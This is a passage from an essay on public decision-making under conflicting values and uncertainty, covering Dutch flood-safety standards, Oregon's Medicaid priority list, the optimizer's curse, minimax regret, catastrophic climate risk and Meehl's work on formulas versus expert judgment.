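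The theories differ on whether D, the compromise between B and C, is justified. The economist Amartya Sen holds that a choice is justified if no alternative is better. D passes this test if the three plans are incommensurable, but fails if the price is only vague, because B or C then scores higher than D whatever the exact price is. So a minister who prefers D cannot justify it only by saying that the right price is hard to determine. She could appeal to incommensurability, or add the minimum requirements that only D meets.

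Chang sets a stricter standard than Sen, because she thinks that only a comparison can justify a choice. On her view, the minister could justify choosing any plan on the shortlist if the plans were on a par, but none of them if they were incomparable. Raz thinks a choice between incomparable plans could still be justified, because the reasons in favour of an option are enough.

If the software has to return a single winner, someone has to enter a single price. An analyst who enters £5.9 million chooses B, and one who enters £6.1 million chooses C. On any of these theories, the facts and the agreed values did not settle that choice.

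### Committing to a reason

Chang distinguishes *given* reasons from *will-based* reasons. Most reasons are given. For example, the deaths that plan C would avoid count in its favour whether or not the minister cares about them. When the given reasons leave two options on a par, Chang thinks a person can create a will-based reason for one of them by committing herself to it.

This theory has the advantage of explaining why people should stick to such choices. If the musician may switch to a slightly worse legal career, and then to a slightly worse musical one, a series of permissible choices can leave her much worse off than when she began. A commitment gives her a reason to stay where she is. A government that keeps redesigning a half-built road has the same problem.

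The theory also changes what an official has to answer for. If she discovers that the evidence favours plan C, she can show it to anyone, and she is mainly responsible for having read it carefully. If B and C are on a par, her commitment explains why she chose C and the evidence cannot, so she cannot truthfully tell the people who lose by the choice that the numbers required it.

Chang allows people to create reasons by an act of will only when the given reasons have run out, which makes this power less convenient for officials than it may seem. An official who relies on it must first show that the given reasons have run out, and the official's critics can dispute that. A harder problem is that Chang's examples concern people deciding how to live their own lives. The musician bears most of the consequences of her commitment, whereas a minister commits people who may care about different things.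 The minister's commitment can bind them only if her office gives her the right to make it on their behalf, and a theory of individual choice does not settle that question of legitimacy.

### A limit on the risk to each person

People also object to a single scale because it allows large gains for many to outweigh anything that happens to one person. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints" on the pursuit of any goal. A side constraint forbids violating one person's right even when this would prevent several similar violations, whereas a heavy weight on rights would favour the violation in such cases.

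Dutch flood protection combines an optimisation with a constraint of this general kind. After a flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out how high a dike should be. Raising it costs money (*I*) but reduces the expected damage from flooding (*R*, discounted to the present), so the best height is the one with the lowest total cost:

$$K = I + R$$

Kind (2014) describes a modern model that builds partly on van Dantzig's and deals better with fixed costs and economic growth. According to *Fundamentals of Flood Protection*, a handbook by the Dutch expert network ENW, the calculation behind the present standards valued each death at €6.7 million and added €12,500 for each person a flood would affect, to cover such things as lost mementoes and the trouble of evacuation.

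On this calculation alone, a thinly populated area could get weak dikes, because a flood there would destroy little. The Dutch therefore added a limit. Nobody living behind a primary flood defence should face a yearly risk of dying in a flood above 1 in 100,000:

$$P \times m \times (1-e) \le \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

Here *P* is the yearly probability of a flood, *m* is the share of people present who would die in it, and *e* is the share who would get out beforehand. Suppose total cost in an area is lowest at a yearly flood probability of 1 in 300, a flood would kill 1% of those present, and nobody could leave in time. Each resident's yearly risk of death would be 1 in 30,000, more than three times the limit, so the dike must be strong enough to reduce the yearly flood probability to 1 in 1,000. In a small, deep polder (an area of drained land) that fills quickly, 10% might die, and the flood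 probability must then be no higher than 1 in 10,000.

For each stretch of dike, the stricter of the two results became the basis for the standard. ENW reports that the personal limit decided about a third of the stretches and the economic calculation most of the rest. Six stretches in the south-west got standards that also reflect the danger of very many people dying at once. The standards took effect on 1 January 2017, according to *Delta decision*, published by the government's flood-safety programme, the Delta Programme. The programme says the purpose of the limit is equality. The old policy did not guarantee everyone behind the dikes the same basic protection, according to its *What are the consequences of the new policy relating to flood risk*.

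The guarantee may not hold for every resident. ENW explains that the calculation used the average death rate for each neighbourhood, so someone who cannot climb the stairs may face a risk well above the limit. Costs also influenced the limit. A state committee had recommended 1 in a million in 2008, but the government settled for a figure ten times higher. Where the limit is stricter than the economic standard, the Dutch are paying more than €6.7 million for each further death avoided, after subtracting the damage that the stronger dike prevents, because the economic calculation had already justified every improvement that cost less per death avoided. People who think that only the total number of deaths matters will want to spend that money elsewhere. Supporters of the limit can answer that the few residents of a small polder have as strong a claim to basic safety as anyone in Rotterdam.

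### Oregon's ranking of treatments

Oregon tried to rank medical treatments on one scale and gave up. In 1989 the state decided to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line, and to pay for this partly by covering fewer treatments. A commission had to list treatments in order of importance, and the legislature would then fund them from the top of the list until the money ran out. The commission consisted of five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four representatives of consumers and purchasers of health care.

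The commission asked doctors how well each treatment worked and surveyed 1,001 residents about how badly various symptoms would affect them. Its formula divided a treatment's cost by the improvement it brought, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), multiplied by the number of years the improvement lasted. The lower the result, the higher the treatment's place on the list. The draft of 1990 ranked more than 1,600 pairs of a condition and a treatment. David Hadorn gave these examples in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991), from rounded figures:

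| Treatment | Cost | Improvement | Years | Cost per unit of benefit | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental caps for exposed tooth pulp | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | $119 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | $118 | 372 |
| Splints for the jaw joint | $99 | 0.16 | 5 | $123 | 376 |
| Removal of the appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123 | 377 |

An untreated ectopic pregnancy or appendicitis can kill. But the state could cap 150 teeth for the price of one appendix operation, and under the formula those caps counted as slightly more benefit than saving the patient's life.

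DiPrete and Coffman, who worked for the commission, recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (2007) that every member found the ranking unacceptable. It placed cheap cures for minor conditions, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, above moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. The commissioners concluded that the formula could measure the cost of correcting a condition but not the importance of treating it.

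The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, later found that nobody had good enough data to rank all treatments scientifically by effectiveness or cost-effectiveness. Hadorn thought better data would not have helped, because people feel a special duty to rescue someone in danger of dying, whatever the cost per unit of benefit.

Baron and Ubel (2001), in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, tested whether the commissioners might have made a psychological mistake. They asked 70 people online to rate 16 treatments with the costs shown, then showed each person the ranking their ratings produced. People tended to move expensive and highly beneficial treatments up, apparently because they paid less attention to cost when looking at a finished list. But the tendency was weak (the average correlation between a treatment's cost and the wish to move it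 up was 0.11), and 23 of the 70 changed nothing. It can hardly explain why commissioners who had spent months on the subject were unanimous in their rejection.

Baron and Ubel also found a flaw in the ratings that would justify the commissioners' reaction. People exaggerate minor complaints when they rate them on a scale that runs down to death. In earlier research by Ubel, people gave a harmless cyst on the hand an average score of 92 out of 100, which makes it about a twelfth as bad as dying. Oregon's formula attributed roughly the same benefit to a dental cap. In Baron and Ubel's experiments, people wanted fewer changes to the list if they had first considered which half of the scale a treatment belonged in. So the commissioners may have been reacting in part to bad measurements, which a more careful survey could have corrected.

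The commission went on to rank the treatments, so none of this shows that they were incommensurable. It sorted them into 17 categories, put treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery first, and used effectiveness and cost to order treatments within each category. Under this ordering, no number of capped teeth can outweigh an appendix operation. The commission also moved some items by hand. In 2006 it returned to a formula, but this one multiplied each treatment's score by a weight for its category, from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for inconsequential care, and used cost only to break ties.

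In August 1992 the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rejected Oregon's plan, which used the revised list, mainly because it would have discriminated against disabled people and so violated their rights under the Americans with Disabilities Act, according to HHS's *Medicaid* (1992). Officials objected that the residents surveyed might have rated life with a disability too low. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) calls these grounds "somewhat questionable" and notes that some Oregonians suspected an election-year motive. The legal objection restricted the reasons the commission could use in its ranking but had little effect on the order. The commission removed the survey answers and started again with a different method, and about 85% of the items ended up almost where they had been.

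The list has been in use since 1994. Willamette Week's *Bill to Alter Oregon Health Plan “Is Dead,” Sponsor Says* (2026) reported that a bill to remove it from state law died in committee in February 2026. The state health agency still plans to change the list's structure to comply with federal rules.

### Right decisions that wrong someone

The decision that led to the list came in 1987, when Oregon's legislature stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid because basic care, including care for pregnant women, would help far more people for the same money. That year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, needed a bone marrow transplant and died without one. John Kitzhaber, who designed the plan, was president of the state senate and an emergency doctor. In Willamette Week's *John Kitzhaber Is Still Fighting for His Oregon Health Plan* (2026), he recalls a patient who had lost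 his Medicaid cover through decisions Kitzhaber and his colleagues had just made. The man could no longer afford his blood pressure medicine, stopped taking it, and then had a massive stroke.

Michael Walzer argues in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973) that a political act can be the right thing to do and still leave the person who does it guilty of a wrong. In his main example, a leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who may know where bombs are hidden in blocks of flats. Walzer thinks a good leader might have to give the order, and that he shows he is good by believing he has done wrong and accepting the guilt.

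Bernard Williams gave a more general account in *Ethical Consistency* (1965). When two obligations conflict and someone acts on the weightier one, the other is not shown to be mistaken, as a factual belief is when a conflicting belief turns out to be true. The unmet obligation leaves a *moral remainder*, which may be a reason to apologise, explain or make amends. In a later essay on politicians, Williams added that the victims of a justified act may still have a fair complaint, and that leaders who are reluctant to commit such acts are more likely to avoid them when they are unnecessary.

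Kai Nielsen argues in *There Is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (1996) that someone who chooses the lesser evil has done what he ought to do, so he may feel guilty but isn't. Nielsen is right that feeling guilty doesn't prove that he is guilty. The Stanford entry makes the related point that regret can be reasonable even when one option is clearly better, because what we gain does not replace what we lose. So a moral remainder doesn't show that the options were incommensurable.

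A decision leaves a remainder only if the person who loses had a claim. The tortured prisoner clearly had one. Coby Howard's claim is less certain because no state can pay for every treatment, but Oregon had covered transplants until that year and withdrew the coverage from people who had no other. If he had a claim, the legislature owed his family an explanation, and the number of pregnant women it had helped would be only part of it.

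### Replies from defenders of calculation

Defenders of calculation reply, rightly, that officials trade these values against each other whether they say so or not. Even if the values are incommensurable, officials need a reason to pay far more to avoid a death on the railways than in hospitals. But a single decision doesn't show that an official has a fixed rate of exchange between these values that she must apply everywhere. If plans B and C are on a par, two reasonable ministers could choose differently.

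They also point out that a model can include limits, as the Dutch standards do. Oregon's categories show that a ranking can prevent trivial benefits from together counting as much as a life. Anyone who rejects optimisation because it ignores rights should therefore first ask whether adding a constraint would meet the objection. A model can also subtract points from any option that wrongs somebody. This is a sensible way to avoid such options, but if one of them still ranks first, the deduction does nothing for the person wronged.

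The most serious reply is that people may die because officials refuse to put a price on something. Raz thought that some refusals to set a price are part of what we value. In his view, someone who would name a price for leaving their spouse for a month has misunderstood marriage. Elizabeth Anderson similarly argues that there is often no good reason to compare the overall worth of two goods. Chang replies that we sometimes have to compare them, and a health budget is an obvious case. Before Oregon had its list, only 57% of its residents below the poverty line qualified for Medicaid. According to Bodenheimer, the new plan enrolled about 100,000 more people, and the share of Oregonians without insurance fell from 14% to 12% between 1991 and 1995 while the national figure rose slightly.

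The list deserves only part of the credit, because the treatments below the line made up about a tenth of medical costs and the state also spent more. Some patients have also received treatments below the line. The private health plans that care for most Medicaid patients in Oregon receive a fixed sum per person and may pay for treatments that the list excludes. In the 1990s a committee at one of these plans approved a $75,000 bone marrow transplant, of unproven benefit, for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour. The committee could not identify the other patients who might have used the money, as it could the child.

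## Why the calculated optimum may mislead under uncertainty

The road plans in the earlier examples came with exact figures for money and deaths avoided. A real minister has only estimates, some too high and some too low. Even if the errors cancel out across all the plans, the plan that ranks first tends to be overestimated, because overestimating a plan makes it more likely to rank first.

### Why the winner disappoints

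James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper of the same name. They imagine three options that are all truly worth zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with a random error that has a standard deviation of one, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within one unit of the truth. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average. Anyone who picks that option and believes the estimate can expect to be disappointed by that amount, even though none of the estimates was biased. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54. If the errors had a standard deviation of £20 million, the best-looking of ten equally good projects would, on average, seem about £31 million better than it was.

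Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers options of any value. Let *i* be the option with the highest estimate and *j* the option that is truly best. The estimate for *i* is at least as high as the estimate for *j*, and the true value of *i* is no higher than the true value of *j*. Therefore:

$$\text{estimate}_i - \text{true value}_i \;\ge\; \text{estimate}_j - \text{true value}_j$$

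If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side is zero on average, so the left-hand side can't average less than zero.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average overstatement falls to 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The overstatement figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007), who named the curse, published after a consultant spotted a mistake in their simulation. Their original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 instead.

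Shared errors also weaken the curse. If every estimate relies on the same forecast of traffic growth, a mistake in the forecast raises or lowers them all and has little effect on which option ranks first. The curse is therefore worst when an analyst searches through many options of similar value using separate, noisy estimates. Boston's search for a timetable could do little to inflate a simple count, such as the number of pupils starting before 8:00, but the hoped-for savings were an estimate and so more likely to be overstated.

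The calculated optimum can be badly misleading when a system makes a separate decision for each person. Several countries have used software to help decide where refugees should settle. A model predicts from past cases how likely each refugee is to find work in each city, and a program then looks for the placements with the highest predicted employment. Two research teams estimated the gain in employment at between 22% and 75%, but they had to use predictive models to estimate what would have happened to people in cities where they never lived. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tests the usual evaluation method on an artificial population that closely resembles the real one, except that no way of placing people could do better than chance. The method still reported a gain of around 60%.

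An obvious remedy is to choose the placements with a model fitted to one half of the data and evaluate them with a model fitted to the other half. This deals with random errors, but two models of the same type can also share systematic ones. For example, statisticians restrain such models from making extreme predictions where they have little data, which can distort both models' predictions in the same direction. A more reliable method is to check whether refugees found work when chance had sent them to the city the program would have chosen. This requires a great deal of data and known odds of each placement. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from the past decade in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from similar policies, and all but two had used a predictive model to measure those gains.

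The criticism does not prove that refugee matching fails, and one of the two teams responded to it by developing estimates that don't depend on a predictive model. But a minister who hears that a system will raise employment by 60% should ask how that figure was estimated.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the analyst would have expected before doing the analysis. Suppose that past road schemes of the same kind brought an average benefit of *m*, and that their benefits varied around this average with a standard deviation of τ. These two numbers describe the analyst's *prior*. The estimate for a new scheme is *y*, and its error has a standard deviation of *s*. The corrected estimate starts at *m* and moves some fraction *b* of the way towards *y*:

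$$\text{corrected estimate} = m + b\,(y - m)$$

If *b* is too large, the analyst takes noise for information. If it is too small, she ignores real differences between schemes. The average squared error of the corrected estimate is

$$b^2 s^2 + (1-b)^2 \tau^2$$

and it is smallest when

$$b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*. If the true benefits and the errors both follow bell curves, it gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Someone who ranks options by the corrected figures then won't be disappointed on average, provided their prior belief about the benefits is right.

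The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose past schemes brought £80 million on average, with a standard deviation of £15 million. Analysts estimate that a coast road would bring £120 million, with an error of £30 million because so much depends on tourism. They estimate that a bypass would bring £100 million, with an error of only £10 million.

$$\text{Coast road: } 80 + \frac{15^2}{15^2+30^2}\times 40 = 80 + 0.2 \times 40 = 88$$

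$$\text{Bypass: } 80 + \frac{15^2}{15^2+10^2}\times 20 \approx 80 + 0.69 \times 20 \approx 94$$

The bypass is now ahead. A minister who chose it against a recommendation based on the raw figures would be doing so for a purely statistical reason, and could defend the choice to someone who shared all the values in the objective function.

If the two estimates were equally noisy and had the same prior, the correction would move both the same fraction of the way towards £80 million and keep their order. The curse would then give the minister no reason to prefer the second option to the first, but might be a reason to build neither. For example, estimates of £120 million and £110 million, each with an error of £30 million, shrink to £88 million and £86 million. If each scheme cost £100 million, both would look worth building before the correction but not after it.

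The weak point is the prior. If past schemes had varied by £40 million instead of £15 million, the corrected figures would be about £106 million for the coast road and £99 million for the bypass, and the original order would return. The order switches at a standard deviation of about £26 million. Ben-Haim asks where an analyst is supposed to get these distributions. There may be hundreds of past schemes to draw on for an ordinary bypass, but none for the first project of its kind. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), which comes from work on large-scale online experiments at Meta, warns that results can be especially sensitive to the prior when the same experiment both selects the winner and measures it. An official who dislikes the coast road could also choose which past schemes are "of the same kind" so that it ranks lower,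 so it would be wise to settle the prior before anyone sees the estimates.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction also depends on what the decision-maker needs. A minister may mainly want to avoid choosing the wrong road, while her finance department wants an accurate forecast of what the chosen road will bring.

### When nobody can supply the probabilities

Shrinkage requires knowing roughly how large the errors are. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out or measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't.

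Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people may treat known and unknown odds differently. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins the prize. They seem to think that fewer than half the balls in the second urn are red when betting on red, and that fewer than half are black when betting on black, but both can't be true. Some theorists consider this a mistake, and others consider it a sensible reaction to not knowing the odds.

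Under *deep uncertainty*, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. Analysts in this situation often write as though they were not. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, calls their confidence "incredible certitude", meaning that nobody should believe it. His *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) argues that policy predictions often depend on critical but unsupported assumptions. One of its examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress a single figure, with no range, for a bill's effect on the federal deficit over ten years. His *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the analyst's dilemma as a "Law of Decreasing Credibility": stronger assumptions produce more definite conclusions but leave less reason to believe them.

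Now imagine that policy A yields 100 if the analysts' model is right and 0 if it is wrong, while policy B yields 70 and 60. If *p* is the probability that the model is right, the expected values are:

$$A: 100p \qquad\qquad B: 70p + 60(1-p) = 60 + 10p$$

A has the higher expected value only if *p*, the probability that the model is correct, is more than two-thirds. A computer that calculates as if the model were certain to be correct will recommend A. But a minister who is 60% confident in the model should choose B, even if she only wants to maximize expected value, because A's expected value is then 60 and B's is 66.

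If nobody can defend a figure for *p*, she needs a rule that doesn't use one. Under *maximin*, she picks the option with the best worst case, which is B. Under *minimax regret*, she compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

| Policy | Regret if the model is right | Regret if the model is wrong | Largest regret |
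|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 0 | **30** |

This also leads to B, but the two rules can produce different choices. If A yielded 100 and 59 while B yielded 61 and 60, a minister using maximin would still choose B, risking a loss of 39 to avoid a loss of 1. She would choose A under minimax regret. Manski prefers minimax regret because an option with a small maximum regret is close to the best whatever the truth turns out to be.

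He also shows that when a planner has two treatments for people she can't tell apart, and doesn't know which treatment is better, minimax regret leads her to use both. In the original example, she would give a third of the people A and the rest B. The result would be 80 if the model is right and 40 if it is wrong. Each is 20 short of the best possible, so the largest regret is lower than for either policy alone. The government could also learn from comparing the two groups. However, a job-training scheme can be split this way but a dam can't, and some people would get the worse treatment by lot.

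Minimax regret has a stranger defect, which is that the choice between two policies can depend on a third that will be rejected. Suppose someone proposes policy C, which would yield 160 if the model is right and lose 50 if it is wrong. The largest regret is then 60 for A, 90 for B and 110 for C, so under this rule the minister should switch from B to A, even though she will reject C. Anyone who can add options to the list could exploit this.

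### Plans that are good enough in many futures

Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, used the word *satisficing* in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Ben-Haim turns the idea into a rule for uncertain estimates. The decision-maker first sets a minimum, *q*, and then picks the option whose estimate could be wrong by the most, relative to its usual error, before the result fell below *q*:

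$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{estimate} - q}{\text{error}}$$

In the example of the coast road and the bypass, if the minister needs at least £80 million, the coast road scores (120 − 80)/30, or about 1.3, and the bypass scores 2. If she needs £95 million, perhaps to repay a loan, the coast road scores about 0.8 and the bypass 0.5. The two score equally at £90 million. This rule needs no prior, but the choice of road now depends on how much is enough, which the engineers can't tell her.

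*Robust decision making*, developed at RAND, an American policy research organisation, applies similar thinking to whole plans. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for conditions shared by the futures in which it fails. Then they modify the plan to deal with those conditions, test it again, and show decision-makers the trade-offs of each version.

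Robert Lempert and David Groves describe one application in *Identifying and Evaluating Robust Adaptive Policy Responses to Climate Change for Water Management Agencies in the American West* (2010). The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles, already had a long-term plan. The researchers found that the plan could lead to shortages and high costs if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water by more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. Allowing the agency to adapt the plan over time eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes. A more ambitious version eliminated more than 80%. Under it, the agency would expand a groundwater storage programme and recycle water sooner, monitor supply and demand, and invest in efficiency and in capturing storm water only if shortages threatened.

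The percentages are shares of simulated futures and don't measure how likely each future is. Including more extreme droughts would make the cautious plans look better. Someone also had to decide what counted as a high cost. Still, the agency learned from the exercise which assumptions its plan depended on and what to watch for. Optimising a plan for one rainfall forecast would not have revealed this, and managers might have found out only during a drought.

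### Catastrophes too rare to measure

Simulating more futures doesn't tell us how much to spend on avoiding the worst ones. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought that cost-benefit analyses of climate change left out what may be the most important part of the problem.

The *tails* of a probability distribution are its extreme ends. A bell curve has thin tails, which means that probability falls so quickly as outcomes get more extreme that an analyst can usually ignore the far end and get nearly the same answer. In a fat tail, probability falls much more slowly. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that fat tails are hard to avoid when evidence is limited. Extreme events are rare, so there is little data on how often they happen. Even if the outcomes follow a bell curve, nobody knows exactly how wide it is, and averaging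 over all the possible widths produces a fatter tail than any one bell curve has.

Losing a given amount hurts people more the poorer they already are. In Weitzman's model, as disasters become more severe, this harm grows faster than their probability shrinks. As a result, there is no limit to how much people should be willing to give up today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. He called this the "dismal theorem".

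Weitzman did not think society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. An analyst can remove the infinity by capping the possible losses, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap. To set a cap, Weitzman adapted the value of a statistical life to cover something like civilisation as a whole, though he didn't claim to know the right value. If the value is 1,000 times a person's consumption and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life, his formula implies that people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. At 100 times consumption, which is nearer to ordinary estimates for one human life, the figure is about 33%.

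Weitzman averaged the upper ends of the warming estimates in 22 studies and allowed for extra warming from gases released by thawing soils. He estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". He also criticised economists for extending their formulas for climate damage from small amounts of warming to large ones with hardly any justification. For example, a common type of formula that gives a 2% loss of consumption at 2.5°C gives a loss of only about 25% at 10°C, a temperature at which Weitzman expected mass extinctions.

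Nordhaus, whose DICE model was among those criticized, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He first objected to the assumption that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that were true, the world should spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid however tiny the chance that it would hit. He also thought Weitzman overstated the chance of extreme warming by averaging the upper limits of the studies instead of combining their evidence. A study with 10 observations has a much higher upper limit than one with 10,000, and averaging the two limits discards most of what the larger study found. He took Antarctic ice records to suggest that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming.

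Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in ten-year falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, but he estimated that Weitzman's result would follow only if people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman had assumed.

Nordhaus is right about the theorem taken literally, and Weitzman had already accepted that an analyst could remove the infinity. Later science has also made extreme warming look less likely. By averaging, Weitzman estimated a 5% chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause more than 7°C of warming, before he allowed for the extra gases. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, put the upper end of its "very likely" range for the same doubling at 5°C.

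But a limit on temperature does not by itself limit the damage. Weitzman had anticipated this reply and answered that nobody knows what 10°C of warming would do to human welfare. The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because when one country's economy collapses, other countries can still trade with it and send aid. That would be much harder if the disaster were worldwide.

Nordhaus offers a test that officials could use to check whether a calculated optimum is reliable. For example, a city has to decide how far from a geological fault people must build. Its analysts first plan for earthquakes likely to happen once a century and get 100 metres. They then repeat the calculation for earthquakes that happen once in a thousand years, once in ten thousand, and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, the city can rely on it. If it keeps rising, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the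 calculation gives no optimum, and the official has to decide where to stop.

Someone who wants more caution than a climate model's optimum recommends can therefore cite the small chance of catastrophic warming, but measures to prevent it may also carry a small chance of catastrophe. Weitzman himself asked how the risks of climate change should be compared with the worst risks of nuclear power or of deliberately cooling the climate.

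### Whether better calculation is enough

A defender of optimisation can accept nearly all of this. Shrinkage and regret tables are calculations, and robust decision making uses more computing power than ordinary planning. If the minister worries that the model may be wrong, or worries more about large losses than small ones, the analyst can include the probability of model error and give large losses more weight. The calculated optimum will then account for her worries, leaving her no further reason to depart from it. Weitzman partly agreed, since he thought his result might make a separate rule for unknown odds unnecessary, at least for catastrophes.

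This reply is strongest when a government makes many similar decisions and knows how they usually turn out. If a department faces 100 separate choices between policies like A and B, and its model has been right 80% of the time, choosing A every time yields about 8,000 in total, while choosing B yields 6,800. Officials who applied minimax regret to each case would give up 1,200 to protect themselves from losses that largely cancel out.

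The case for following the calculated optimum is much weaker for a single decision with no track record. If expert opinion on *p* ranges from 50% to 80%, more arithmetic on the same evidence will not show whether it is above two-thirds. The analyst can average the experts' figures, give large losses extra weight, or calculate a compromise between maximin and minimax regret, but someone has to choose the weights in each case. Those weights partly determine how much danger some people must accept so that others may gain, and the people who would lose 60 if policy A failed may not be the ones who would gain 30 if it worked. Choosing the weights is therefore the same kind of value judgement as setting the price of a death avoided.

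In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022), Stephen DeCanio, Manski and Alan Sanstad applied minimax regret to disagreements about both climate models and the discount rate. With most of the weightings of costs against damage that they tried, the rule kept warming below 2°C, well below the optimum in Nordhaus's recent work. The two studies differ in other respects, so the rule doesn't explain the whole gap, but a government that adopted either target would also adopt the rule behind it.

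Facts still limit which rule an official can reasonably choose. She has less reason for caution if the decision is easy to reverse, and more reason to follow the model if it has a good record. Uncertainty alone doesn't favour leaving things as they are, because the results of doing nothing may be just as uncertain. If she uses expected value for the projects she likes and minimax regret for the ones she doesn't, her preferences are determining her decisions, not the rule.

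## Whether people who depart from recommendations do better

An official who rejects a model's recommendation may believe that her own judgment of the case is better. Psychologists have compared human judgment with formulas since the 1950s, mostly in predictions about individual people, and the formulas have usually been more accurate.

### The case for the formula

Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. He called a prediction clinical if an expert made it by weighing the information in her head, and statistical if it came from a formula or table that anyone could apply with the same result. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two kinds of prediction, such as studies of which students would do well and which parolees would reoffend. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the experts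 or better.

William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, they clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6% to 16%. The two often did about equally well, which is also a reason to use a formula, since it is usually cheaper than an expert.

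Robyn Dawes showed that the formula need not even be a good one. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he simply put every piece of information on a common scale and added it all up:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_i \pm z_i$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is how far a person stands above or below the average on item *i*, and the sign is plus if a high value predicts a good result and minus if it predicts a bad one. In one of Dawes's examples, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of 90 new psychology students from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The simple sum reached 0.60, and random weights with the right signs reached 0.51. Formulas fitted to each judge's own predictions, known as a "model of the judge", reached 0.50,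 so the judges would have done better by applying their own habits mechanically than by considering each case afresh. Experts were still needed to decide which facts to include and which sign to give each one.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein explain results like these in *Noise* (2021) by splitting error into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

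Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter of judgements around that average. In one study, 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was about seven years, but two judges picked at random differed by almost four years, on average, on the same case. A formula removes this scatter because it always gives the same answer for the same facts, but it can still be biased.

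Most of this research compares a formula with an expert working alone. An official who receives a recommendation has both the formula's result and her own judgment, and could in principle follow the formula except where she knows better.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best reason for overruling a formula, which is learning a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Suppose an equation based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now overrule the equation. It leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, but a doctor can verify one, and it will almost certainly keep the professor at home.

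In a 1957 article, Meehl asked when psychologists should use their heads instead of the formula. He answered that they should do so when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". He worried that people who are allowed to make exceptions would think too many cases qualified.

Some arithmetic shows why this is dangerous. Suppose an official reverses the formula in *n* yes-or-no cases, and the formula would have been wrong in a share *q* of them. The number of correct decisions then changes by

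$$nq - n(1-q) = n(2q-1)$$

If a formula is right in 80 cases out of 100 and an official reverses 20 of its recommendations at random, on average she corrects 4 errors and creates 16, leaving 68 correct decisions instead of 80. To break even, she must pick cases in which the formula is wrong half the time, although it is wrong in only a fifth of all cases. If one kind of error does more harm than the other, the break-even point changes, but she still needs to know where the formula fails.

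### Bail judges

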